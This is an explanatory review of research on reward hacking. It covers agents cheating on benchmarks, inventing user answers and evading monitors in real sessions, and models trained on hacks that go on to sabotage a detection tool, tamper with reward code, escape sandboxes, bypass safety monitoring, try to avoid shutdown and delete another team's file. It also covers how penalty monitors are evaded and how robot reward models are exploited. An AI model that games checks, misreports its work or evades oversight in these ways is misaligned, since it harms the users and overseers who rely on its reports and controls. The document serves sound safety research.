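The widest recent comparison is the reward-hacking benchmark in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The benchmark covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which the agent cheated in each scenario, then averages those shares across scenarios. The average was 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

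In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports cheating rates of 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and between 16.6 and 44.1 percent for the four open-weight models. The two highest rates were 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are imprecise (the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent), so the order of the best models could easily change, but the gap between the best and worst models is much too large to be noise.

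Besides tampering with a scorer, Gray Swan counts reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crossing a boundary along the way. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

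### Outside tests

Evaluations give agents more opportunities to cheat than ordinary use does, so cheating rates in evaluations are a poor guide to how often agents cheat in ordinary use. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce studied 8,600 real coding sessions. Rogero includes the study among the evidence of cheating outside tests. Transluce looked for *overselling*, which means giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supports, and *monitor evasion*, which means weakening a review or monitoring process without the user's permission.

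Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8 percent of sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and severe monitor evasion in 1.9 percent. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. A language model judged the cases, and a second model argued against each severe verdict before Transluce accepted it. In one severe case, an agent used a tool to ask the user 16 questions about a project. The tool was broken and returned nothing. The agent invented an answer to each question and saved them all as the user's decisions.

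No program was scoring that agent, so this is not reward hacking in the strict sense. It may have the same cause if training rewarded the appearance of finished work, but that can't be established from the transcripts alone. The transcripts also can't be used to rank models, because each model's sessions came from a different, non-random part of the data.

Users also describe such behaviour in public posts. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents. An automated classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about sessions that went well, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common the behaviour is.

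### Do more capable models cheat more?

Studies disagree on whether more capable models cheat more. According to Rogero's review, Cursor's audit found more cheating in more capable models, except among GPT models, and ImpossibleBench found the same, except among Claude models. SpecBench found less reward hacking in more capable models, and AISI found no clear trend. Some of the most capable models available had the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's results, but GPT-5.6 Sol had set METR's record for cheating only five months earlier.

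Part of the disagreement comes from how the benchmarks work. ImpossibleBench counts a model as cheating only if its exploit works, so a weak model that tries to cheat and fails looks honest. SpecBench tends to make strong models look better. Every leading model passes nearly all the visible tests, so the gap between visible and hidden pass rates is close to the share of hidden tests that a program fails. A better programmer fails fewer of them, even if it is just as willing to cheat. Neither trend therefore shows how willingness to cheat changes with capability.

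Every model in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cheated more on the harder tasks, where an honest solution typically took 23 steps instead of 12. Cheating also rose sharply when Thaman linked five or more steps into one long task. The fifth step is the first whose result the agent can't check for itself. If models cheat mainly when honest work is difficult, a more capable model should cheat less on a fixed set of tasks, because it finds them easier. But evaluators usually give stronger models harder tasks, which could make cheating appear to rise with capability.

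Access to the scoring code or the answers can affect reward hacking more than the choice of model does. o3's reward-hacking rate was more than 43 times as high on one of METR's two suites as on the other, and visible scoring code is one likely reason. More capable agents can probably also exploit the same access better, since they can search a large code history or work out how a grader runs. Cursor's audit depended on such access, so an upward trend there is not surprising.

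Studies also define cheating differently. According to Forkast, METR's definition for GPT-5.6 Sol included exploiting bugs in the evaluation. AISI counts any action outside the task's scope, and Cursor counts looking up a published fix. Studies also calculate cheating rates from different totals. In Kouremetis's data, 37 percent of passes involved cheating, but the passes that involved cheating were only about 15 percent of all runs. A model that passes few tasks could have a high cheating rate among its passes and a low one across all its runs.

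Cheating can also distort measures of capability. Kouremetis found that it inflated some models' pass rates by as much as five times. If researchers rank models by scores that include exploits, the models that cheat most will look more capable than they are, and capability and cheating will appear linked even if they aren't.

Training probably explains much of the remaining difference between models. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved nearly the same share of Thaman's standard tasks, but Opus 4.5 used no exploits, while o3 cheated in 11.8 percent of runs. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1 percent. AISI also attributes the differences between models largely to how developers trained them. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that more capable models cheat more often. But more capable models can carry out exploits that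 weaker ones can't, so the same rate of cheating could do more damage and be harder to notice.

A better test would follow one family of models through training, adjust the tasks to be equally difficult for each version, and count failed attempts as well as successful ones. The developers are best placed to run it because they have the intermediate versions and know which rewards they used.

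## Does learning to cheat make a model misbehave in other ways?

A coding agent that has only learned to skip failing tests is a limited danger, because its developer can protect the test files and its users can check the code. But an agent that has learned to do whatever scores well, or to treat rules as obstacles, could misbehave on tasks nobody thought to protect, including checking other AI systems. Several groups have therefore trained models to cheat on one task and then tested them on others.

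In an early experiment of this kind, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a new task in which it could edit a copy of the code that computed its own reward. The model edited this code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in 7 of those it also changed the tests that might have exposed the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 attempts. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger, who worked on the study, discussed whether the reward-editing task was valid.

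In *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and other models on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating. Each example answer exploited a flawed method of grading a short task, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The models went on to cheat in new settings and preferred less knowledgeable graders when they had a choice. GPT-4.1 also fantasised about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to avoid being shut down. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to unrelated ones *emergent misalignment*. The training used no reward, as the models only imitated answers written for them.

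### Sabotage after training on real coding tasks

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) came much closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tests, either by training it on synthetic documents that described them or by putting hints in the prompt. One way was to end the test program early with the signal for success, before any test could fail. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, with an automatic check as the reward, on coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its real models and knew to be exploitable.

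The model learned to cheat, as expected. At the same point in training, its scores worsened on tests of other kinds of misbehaviour, which it had not been trained to do. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned in about half of its responses about how to hide harmful aims behind a reassuring answer. It also cooperated with malicious users. In the test most relevant to AI safety, it worked as a coding agent on a tool for detecting reward hacking and tried to weaken the tool in 12 percent of runs.

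The researchers then applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved as an agent, so a developer who tested it only by talking to it would have found little wrong. RLHF with a wider variety of prompts was more effective.

One explanation is that a pretrained model has learned from human writing what sort of character cheats, so rewarding it for cheating also strengthens that character's other traits. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) discusses this interpretation of emergent misalignment, though its results suggest that a model can learn several characters and switch between them in response to small cues.

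### Were the hacks planted?

An obvious objection is that Anthropic's researchers used documents to teach the model how to cheat, then put it where cheating was rewarded. The documents themselves could have caused some of the other misbehaviour. In preliminary work, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack, but didn't demonstrate it, could make reward hacking more or less frequent.

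The documents are unlikely to explain the sabotage, because the other misbehaviour appeared when the model began to cheat, some time after it had read them. Preventing the model from cheating during reinforcement learning also prevented the wider misalignment. The hints mostly shortened the model's search for exploits, and models can find exploits without help. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four training scenarios with weaknesses that models consistently learned to exploit in standard reinforcement learning, without being told to cheat.

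A later experiment addresses the objection more directly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company trained a model comparable to its large Claude Opus models on 80 of its own environments, each of which a model had exploited in a real training run or reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulated scenarios, the model broke out of its sandbox, the closed computer environment meant to contain it, and attacked other organisations' systems. It was also willing to tamper with its reward function, give advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader, and bypass safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

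Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on a version of the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved as much. The comparison with the earlier version is more useful because the public models differ in many other ways. But training on 80 faulty environments together exposes a model to far more exploits than it would normally encounter. The experiment addresses the objection that researchers invented the exploits, but it doesn't show how much harm a few such environments do among thousands of sound ones.

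It is less certain whether learning to cheat has contributed to real incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards in outside evaluations, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company suspected that flaws in its training environments were partly responsible, but it also blamed the set-up, in which the models were told they had no internet access when they did. In its September assessment, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. It found that biased reasoning had declined across its production models and hypothesised, with some supporting evidence, that better training environments were the reason.

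### Whose preferences does the model follow?

A model that does what its grader rewards is harder to spot than one that commits sabotage, because it acts just like a helpful model whenever the grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished reward-following from helpfulness in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the o3 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI that Rogero cites. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

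The researchers fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented blog posts, memos and articles describing what the grader rewards, because a capable model might treat a statement in the prompt as false or as part of a test. One copy learned, for instance, that OpenAI's grader rewards double quotation marks in Python code while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, and a second copy learned the reverse. Quotation style doesn't affect how the code runs, so if each copy uses the style its grader supposedly rewards, the grader is guiding its choice.

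The opposing preference is essential. In early trials with only one preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain style, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. A helpful model could likewise assume that users want whatever the grader rewards.

Let $p$ be the share of programs with a certain feature when the grader supposedly prefers it and another party prefers the alternative, and let $q$ be the share when the two preferences are swapped. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

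$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. Using log-odds keeps the measure useful for features that a model already uses almost always or almost never.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. The unmodified model already favoured the grader, and training it to please users reduced this preference without eliminating it. The method is therefore probably more reliable for comparing versions of a model than for determining whom a single model tries to please.

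They then applied it to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly as training went on, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

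The same approach worked for honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then can't finish its coding assignment without the tool. The researchers taught each checkpoint either that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, or that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

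| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards completion (%) | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty (%) | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as it did in the first column, so that column shows its usual behaviour, and nearly all the change came from learning that honesty is rewarded. In the second condition, the model kept its promise even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished, so its honesty depended on the grader. Rewarding honesty therefore seems to produce it, but that honesty might not last in a setting where the model concluded that nobody was grading. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

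Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that others had trained to reward hack. On a harmless choice between two ways of building a list in Python, the reward-hacking version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, the average shift rose from 2 points to 15. Neither way of building a list is cheating, so these models had learned something broader than a set of tricks for passing tests. How much broader seems to vary a good deal between models.

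### Does the habit stay in test-like settings?

A model may learn to chase scores only where it sees signs of a test. Højmark and colleagues accept this possibility and treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. For example, a model might try to please users in ordinary chat but think about graders when given a coding assignment.

Dubiński and colleagues studied such dependence in models trained on other kinds of bad behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of helpful answers and code with undisclosed security flaws, then asked general questions such as how to make money quickly. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers at most 0.4 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 at most 2.1 percent. When a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) asked for the answer as a Python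 string, as in a coding task, the rates rose to 25.0 and 43.3 percent. With 20 percent insecure code, the rates under that prompt were still 22.3 and 31.2 percent.

Cutting the share of insecure code in the training mixture from 90 to 20 percent made little difference to GPT-4o under the coding prompt. This suggests that even a small share of exploitable environments may be harmful, although these models learned from example answers rather than rewards.

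Later training on good behaviour reduced misbehaviour more. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models fine-tuned entirely on insecure code and trained them on 10,000 helpful and harmless answers. Misaligned answers fell to 0.41 percent with the coding prompt, about ten times the rate without it. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model kept more of its misbehaviour after RLHF. In both studies, misbehaviour persisted on tasks that resembled the original training.

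The objection is partly right, because the misbehaviour often depends on context. That dependence offers limited protection with a coding agent, since much of the work it is used for resembles the tasks on which it learned to cheat. A trivial cue can also trigger the misbehaviour. After GPT-4o was trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous, none of its answers about a boring road trip were misaligned, but 8.7 percent of its answers about a boring fishing trip were.

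### Closing loopholes in training

The most direct remedy is to stop the exploit from earning reward. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) covers the agents that Rogero describes as trying other commands when some were blocked. It notes that agents in software-repair tasks can copy a published fix from a project's history, as Poolside's did, and that many new exploits emerged in the later stages of reinforcement learning. The team could not cut off the internet because agents need it to install software and read documentation. Instead, it blocked any command that contained both a link to the repository and a word such as "git", "curl" or "wget", and told the agent that the action was prohibited.

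After this change, the team inspected runs by hand and reported that reward hacking was "effectively eliminated". But inspectors can confirm only that the exploits they recognise are gone, and a rule that depends on particular words may miss a download made another way. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a more active search. Its developers removed later commits from each project and isolated the environments from the network, then used a "hack agent" to look for remaining exploits. The agent found many that the developers had not seen in training and their clean-up did not cover. They blocked these and ran the agent again.

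A model can keep trying an exploit that never worked during training. *SWE-Master* (2026) blocked attempts to retrieve fixes throughout fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Once the restriction on Git, the tool that stores a project's history, was lifted, the paper identified 28 attempts to cheat with it, of which 57.1 percent produced a correct solution. The model's overall success rate fell slightly, from 61.4 to 58.4 percent. The paper suggests that the model had never had the chance to become good at cheating. Some inclination to cheat seems to have remained despite the blocking.

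Anthropic's experience suggests that such checks are hard to maintain at scale. Anthropic says it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. By spring, the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them.

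In April Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for exploits, broken tasks or misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after repairs. Some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic had also accidentally trained on some of its models' chains of thought, which risks teaching them to hide their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the company for one such error, which exposed about 8 percent of the chains of thought to the reward.

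### Penalties, and a way round them

If a monitor catches some of the cheating, a developer can subtract reward whenever it raises a flag. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, show how this penalty can fail. They trained Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic puzzle in which the model had to reach a target by combining given numbers, using each once. The model returned both a solution and the function that tested it, and earned full reward if the solution passed the test. The monitor recognised only one hack, in which the model replaced the test with one that always passes.

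Without a penalty, the model used that hack in most runs. With a penalty, it stopped using the hack completely, but in about 26 percent of runs it deleted the rule against reusing numbers. The monitor could not detect the deletion, so a developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating.

Ward and colleagues propose a method called GRAFT, which leaves the reward unchanged. It adds two sets of new parameters to the model, one of which the developer deletes after training. When the monitor flags a run, the training update changes only this disposable set; otherwise it changes both. Because a flagged hack still receives its full reward, evading the monitor brings no extra reward. In the puzzle experiment, the model used the obvious hack in up to 38 percent of runs before the deletion, and hacks of every kind fell almost to zero afterward. The final model's honest success rate was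 about 16 percentage points above the starting model's.

The disposable parameters sometimes affected other kinds of hacking in other environments. This suggests that different exploits can share some internal mechanisms, which would help explain why cheating spreads. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) caution that they tested only small models and simple monitors. Before the reinforcement learning, they had also fine-tuned the puzzle model on data that gave it a hacking rate of 4.7 percent, so that it would explore hacking more consistently.

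### Permitting the exploit

A stranger remedy is to tell the model during training that it may cheat. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding the instruction "hard-code the solution to pass the tests" to the training prompts. The developer removes the instruction before releasing the model. A model that cheats when told to is following instructions, so rewarding it needn't teach it to defy its users.

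MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, even though the model cheated in more than 99 percent of its training runs. This result is the best evidence that the spread depends on how the model interprets cheating as well as on how often it cheats. Inoculation is less dependable for preventing the cheating itself. In Ward and colleagues' puzzle, it reduced hacking without eliminating it, although it did as well as GRAFT in a version where only half of the prompts could be hacked.

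Dubiński and colleagues found that an inoculated model may still misbehave when a prompt resembles the one used in training. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on examples that gave it Adolf Hitler's tastes and biography. The model then claimed to be Hitler in 31 percent of responses to a question in the same format as the examples. When training included an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character, seven of ten models made the claim in at most 1 percent of responses once the prompt was removed. Restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100 percent. Some models also made the claim when told never to adopt unexpected characters, an instruction with similar wording but the opposite meaning.

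The gap is probably smaller in the reinforcement learning that companies use, where a model learns from its own outputs and reasons before it answers. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it to give false answers to trivia questions. When they later gave it the original inoculation prompt with other questions, its answers were misaligned 21.6 percent of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 percent if GPT-4.1 had written them. In the second case, harmless prompts with similar wording no longer had any effect. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. Including the reasoning in the training data reduced the problem too, but did not remove it. A developer who uses inoculation should therefore test the finished model with prompts worded like the inoculation prompt, including some that forbid the behaviour.

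## What have robots and simulated bodies done to score without doing the task?

Many coding tasks come with automated tests, but for a robot told to open a drawer or fold a towel, someone first has to decide how to score the result. The scoring method largely determines which exploits are possible.

### Where robot rewards come from

The oldest method is to write a formula over quantities such as positions, speeds and joint angles. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives one for the simulated backflip that Christiano and colleagues also taught with human comparisons. It took two hours to write. If $b$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ the robot's height, $v$ roughly the power of its motors and $s$ its backward speed along the ground, the reward at each moment is

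$$r = b\,(1 + 0.3h + 0.1v + 0.05s)$$

The formula has no term for completing a turn or landing. The robot trained on it still learned to flip, but less elegantly than the robot trained on human comparisons.

Formulas like this need exact measurements. A simulator can supply them, but in a real kitchen there is no readily available measurement of how well a towel is folded. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues write in *RoboReward* (2026) that rewards for physical robots have usually come either from people who label each attempt or from brittle formulas that engineers tune by trial and error.

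Language models can now write reward formulas as short programs, and *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that do this. People can read these programs to see how they compute the score. But the programs usually depend on the same simulator variables as hand-written formulas, and they fail in the same way if those variables don't capture the task.

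Human comparisons avoid the need for a formula, but people must keep watching the robot. *Visual reward models* are meant to replace those people. They take camera images and an instruction, and score how well the robot did. The simplest systems ask an existing vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, whether the robot has completed the task, and use the probability of the answer "true" as the reward. Zhang and colleagues caution that such scores are not calibrated measures of progress. Other groups train a model specifically to score robots.

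### How visual reward models learn to score

Training a model to score robot videos requires videos that already have scores, and few do. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, based the scores on elapsed time instead. They took eleven evenly spaced frames from each recording of a task and labelled them from 0 to 1 in order, assuming that later frames show more progress. Their trained model predicted the exact label 13.9 percent of the time, compared with 13.1 percent for the untrained model, and came within 0.2 of it about half the time. Even so, using these rough scores to weight the examples in imitation training improved policies on all four physical tasks they tried.

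The labels may also be wrong. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* that labels based on time can count elapsed time as progress. If a robot dropped a parcel halfway through a recording, the next frame would still get a higher label.

Robot datasets also contain few failures, because researchers mostly record successful demonstrations for robots to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore created failed examples from successful ones to train their reward model, RoboReward. They either replaced a video's instruction with one the robot had not carried out or cut the video off before the robot had finished. RoboReward scores each attempt from 1 to 5. They trained versions with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on about 45,000 scored episodes.

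Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, combined time labels with comparisons. Their model, Robometer, learned from more than a million recordings of 21 kinds of robot, along with some of people. It has three outputs: the robot's progress at each frame, the probability that it has succeeded, and, when given two videos, which one shows the task done better. The pairs of videos came from three sources:

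- A successful demonstration and a worse attempt at the same task. The failed attempt needs no score, only the label "worse".
- Videos of two different tasks, with the instruction for one of them. The video of the other task gets a progress score of zero.
- A demonstration and a copy of it that runs partly or wholly backwards, with progress labels that fall as the robot appears to undo its work.

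Liang and colleagues gave both videos the same number of frames so that Robometer could not use length as a sign of quality, a shortcut that many language reward models have learned.

The comparisons helped the model distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. On recordings from places the model had never seen, a version trained only on progress labels scored successful attempts 0.08 higher than failed ones on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding comparisons raised this gap to 0.24, and adding real failed attempts raised it to 0.32.

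Real failures remain hard to find. Wang, Niu and colleagues built their dataset to include mistakes, yet its 1,953 recordings of a robot handling parcels contain only 18 stretches of error. They also note that a reversed video may show physically implausible motion and may not look much like a real mistake.

### Older cases

One of the earliest cases, described in *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, 2004), involved a small Lego robot that ran a learning algorithm on board. The robot was meant to follow a marked path to the end, and it earned reward for staying on the path. Although its only actions were to go forward, left or right, it could zigzag slowly backwards by alternating two combinations of moves. It learned to drive up and down the first straight stretch, collecting reward each time. Its sensors were too limited for a reward based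 on its position, so the remedy was an extra reward for moving forward.

Most of the other well-known early cases were simulated. In 1998, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. In a 1994 evolution experiment, virtual creatures that were supposed to walk to a target grew tall and fell over onto it.

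Some simulated bodies exploited errors in the simulator, such as the hide-and-seek agents that rode on boxes. In a 2018 example, a robot arm was supposed to slide a block across a table, but a bug allowed it to move the table instead.

The claw that fooled people by blocking the camera's view was also simulated. Its exploit was the hardest of these to notice because its movements looked like success, whereas anyone who watched the cyclist or the Lego robot could see that something had gone wrong. Exploits of visual reward models can also look plausible.

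### The right action on the wrong object

Liang and colleagues came across such an exploit while comparing the reward models Robometer and RoboReward on a physical arm. They started with π0, a general-purpose robot policy that succeeded at a simple task in 20 percent of trials, and let it practise on the arm. The reward model scored each attempt and decided when it was finished, so people only had to reset the scene.

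After at most 45 minutes of practice, the policy trained with Robometer succeeded in 85 percent of trials and the one trained with RoboReward in 55 percent. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to RoboReward often giving its top score when the arm had done something else, such as picking up the wrong object. Those attempts then ended early with full reward, which reinforced the mistakes. With only 20 trials per policy, the size of the gap is uncertain. On a task with two stages, though, the policy trained with RoboReward didn't improve, while the Robometer policy rose from 20 to 70 percent.

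Luo and colleagues found that Robometer had a similar weakness that was harder to see. In their main task, a simulated arm is instructed to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 millimetres open. A failed attempt is a *wrong-object failure* if the arm pulls the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out. The researchers classified every attempt from the simulator's record of the drawers, which the reward models could not access.

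The researchers began with a policy trained only on demonstrations, which succeeded in 17.2 percent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent. They then trained copies of it by reinforcement learning, with 5,040 attempts in each run. For some copies, the reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success, based on eight camera frames. For others, it was a ground-truth reward computed from how far the middle drawer had opened. The researchers also tried the larger version of RoboReward and the full training recipe published with Robometer, which adds up progress scores and ends an attempt when success seems likely.

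| Reward used in training | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-object failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Ground truth | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five Robometer runs increased both success and wrong-object failures, as did three repeat runs on a second machine. The ground-truth runs used the same starting policy, task and training method, so the reward must have caused the difference. These figures leave out attempts in which the arm opened both drawers. When those are included, attempts that pulled the upper drawer out rose by 15.7 points with Robometer and 5.0 points with the ground-truth reward.

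The policy's success rate rose by more than half in the Robometer runs, which would have pleased a developer who watched only that number. The extra wrong-object failures mostly replaced other failures. Luo and colleagues compared attempts from identical starting conditions before and after training in another set of Robometer runs, which began with a policy that had already had some training on learned rewards. Of the attempts that had failed without opening the wrong drawer, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

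The researchers then tested the policies on a physical arm, facing a cabinet that matched the simulated one in size and position. They gave the starting policy and each type of trained policy 120 trials. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3 percent before training to 24.2 percent after training with Robometer and 10.0 percent after training with the ground truth. Success rose from 10.8 percent to 17.5 percent with Robometer and 20.0 percent with the ground truth. Before training, the arm opened the right drawer slightly more often than the wrong one, but after training with Robometer it opened the wrong one more often.

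Wrong-object failures differed by 14.2 points between the two rewards, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4 to 25, so the true effect on hardware could be much smaller or larger. Luo and colleagues chose this comparison before the first trial, which makes a chance finding less likely.

### Why the reward model looked accurate

The usual test of a reward model is whether it scores successes above failures. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 overall, but only 0.539 when successes were compared with wrong-object failures alone.

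Both figures can be true because the overall AUROC is an average over the kinds of failure, weighted by how common each kind is. Let $\lambda$ be the share of failures that involve the wrong object. Then

$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda\,A_{\text{wrong object}} + (1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{other}}$$

The starting policy failed 424 times in 512 attempts, and 72 of those failures involved the wrong drawer, so the wrong-drawer share of failures, $\lambda$, is about 0.17. Robometer separated successes from wrong-drawer failures with an AUROC of 0.539 and from the other 352 failures with an AUROC of 0.914. Its overall AUROC is therefore $0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914$, or about 0.85. It would still have been about 0.76 if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success.

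Most of the other failures were easy to recognise because the arm achieved little. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. The flattering answers in the earlier worked example had the same advantage as the wrong-object failures.

Robometer seems to recognise the action but not whether it involves the drawer named in the instruction. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle drawer.

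For the policy with earlier training on learned rewards, Robometer scored a random success above a random wrong-object failure only 37 percent of the time, although the overall AUROC was 0.813. Of the 16 highest-scoring attempts in that study, 13 were wrong-object failures.

Optimising strongly for such a reward should eventually reduce the success rate, as happened in a separate experiment. The researchers left this policy unchanged and trained a small program to choose among 24 fixed patterns of the random noise from which the policy generates its movements. In two runs with one training method, the average Robometer score more than doubled. Successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 in one run and from 10 to 4 in the other, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. The falling success rate would at least have warned a developer, whereas the gentler training gave no such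 warning.

These findings seem to conflict with a result from Lee and colleagues, who tested reward models of varying accuracy on three simulated tasks. A reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of the resulting policy. They concluded that this accuracy effectively predicts how well reinforcement learning will work. But they measured only task success, which also rose in Luo and colleagues' main experiments. A reward model can be accurate enough to improve the success rate while the robot still learns to open the wrong drawer.

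### Predicting which scenes go wrong

If Luo and colleagues' explanation is right, they should be able to predict the exploit from the starting policy's attempts alone. An outcome should become more common when its average reward is higher than that of the outcomes it can replace. They tested this on a second simulated task, in which the arm had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby.

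The starting policy chose a cube by its position rather than its colour. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer's scores also depended on position and were higher for stacking whichever cube was in the second position. The researchers therefore predicted that training would increase wrong-object stacks if the decoy was in the second position and reduce them if the two cubes swapped places.

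They also made a prediction about a scene with the target in the first position and a decoy that was sometimes nearly red and sometimes blue. Robometer could distinguish the red cube from the blue one better than from the nearly red one. Because the policy chose the same position whichever decoy was present, training would combine Robometer's preferences from both cases, and on balance these favoured the target.

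All three predictions were correct. With the near-red decoy in the second position, wrong-object stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent of attempts after Robometer training, while training on the ground truth eliminated them. In the other two scenes, Robometer training also eliminated wrong-object stacks, and success reached 88 and 84 percent.

This result is the best evidence for the explanation because the researchers made their predictions before training, and one of the scenes differed from the first only in where the cubes were. It also shows that a single test scene can mislead. When the target happened to be in a position that Robometer scored higher, the flaw helped the robot succeed, and a developer who tested only that scene would have thought the reward was excellent.

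### A check before training and a repair

Developers can apply the same reasoning before training. They run the starting policy once, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score all the attempts with the reward model. If wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common.

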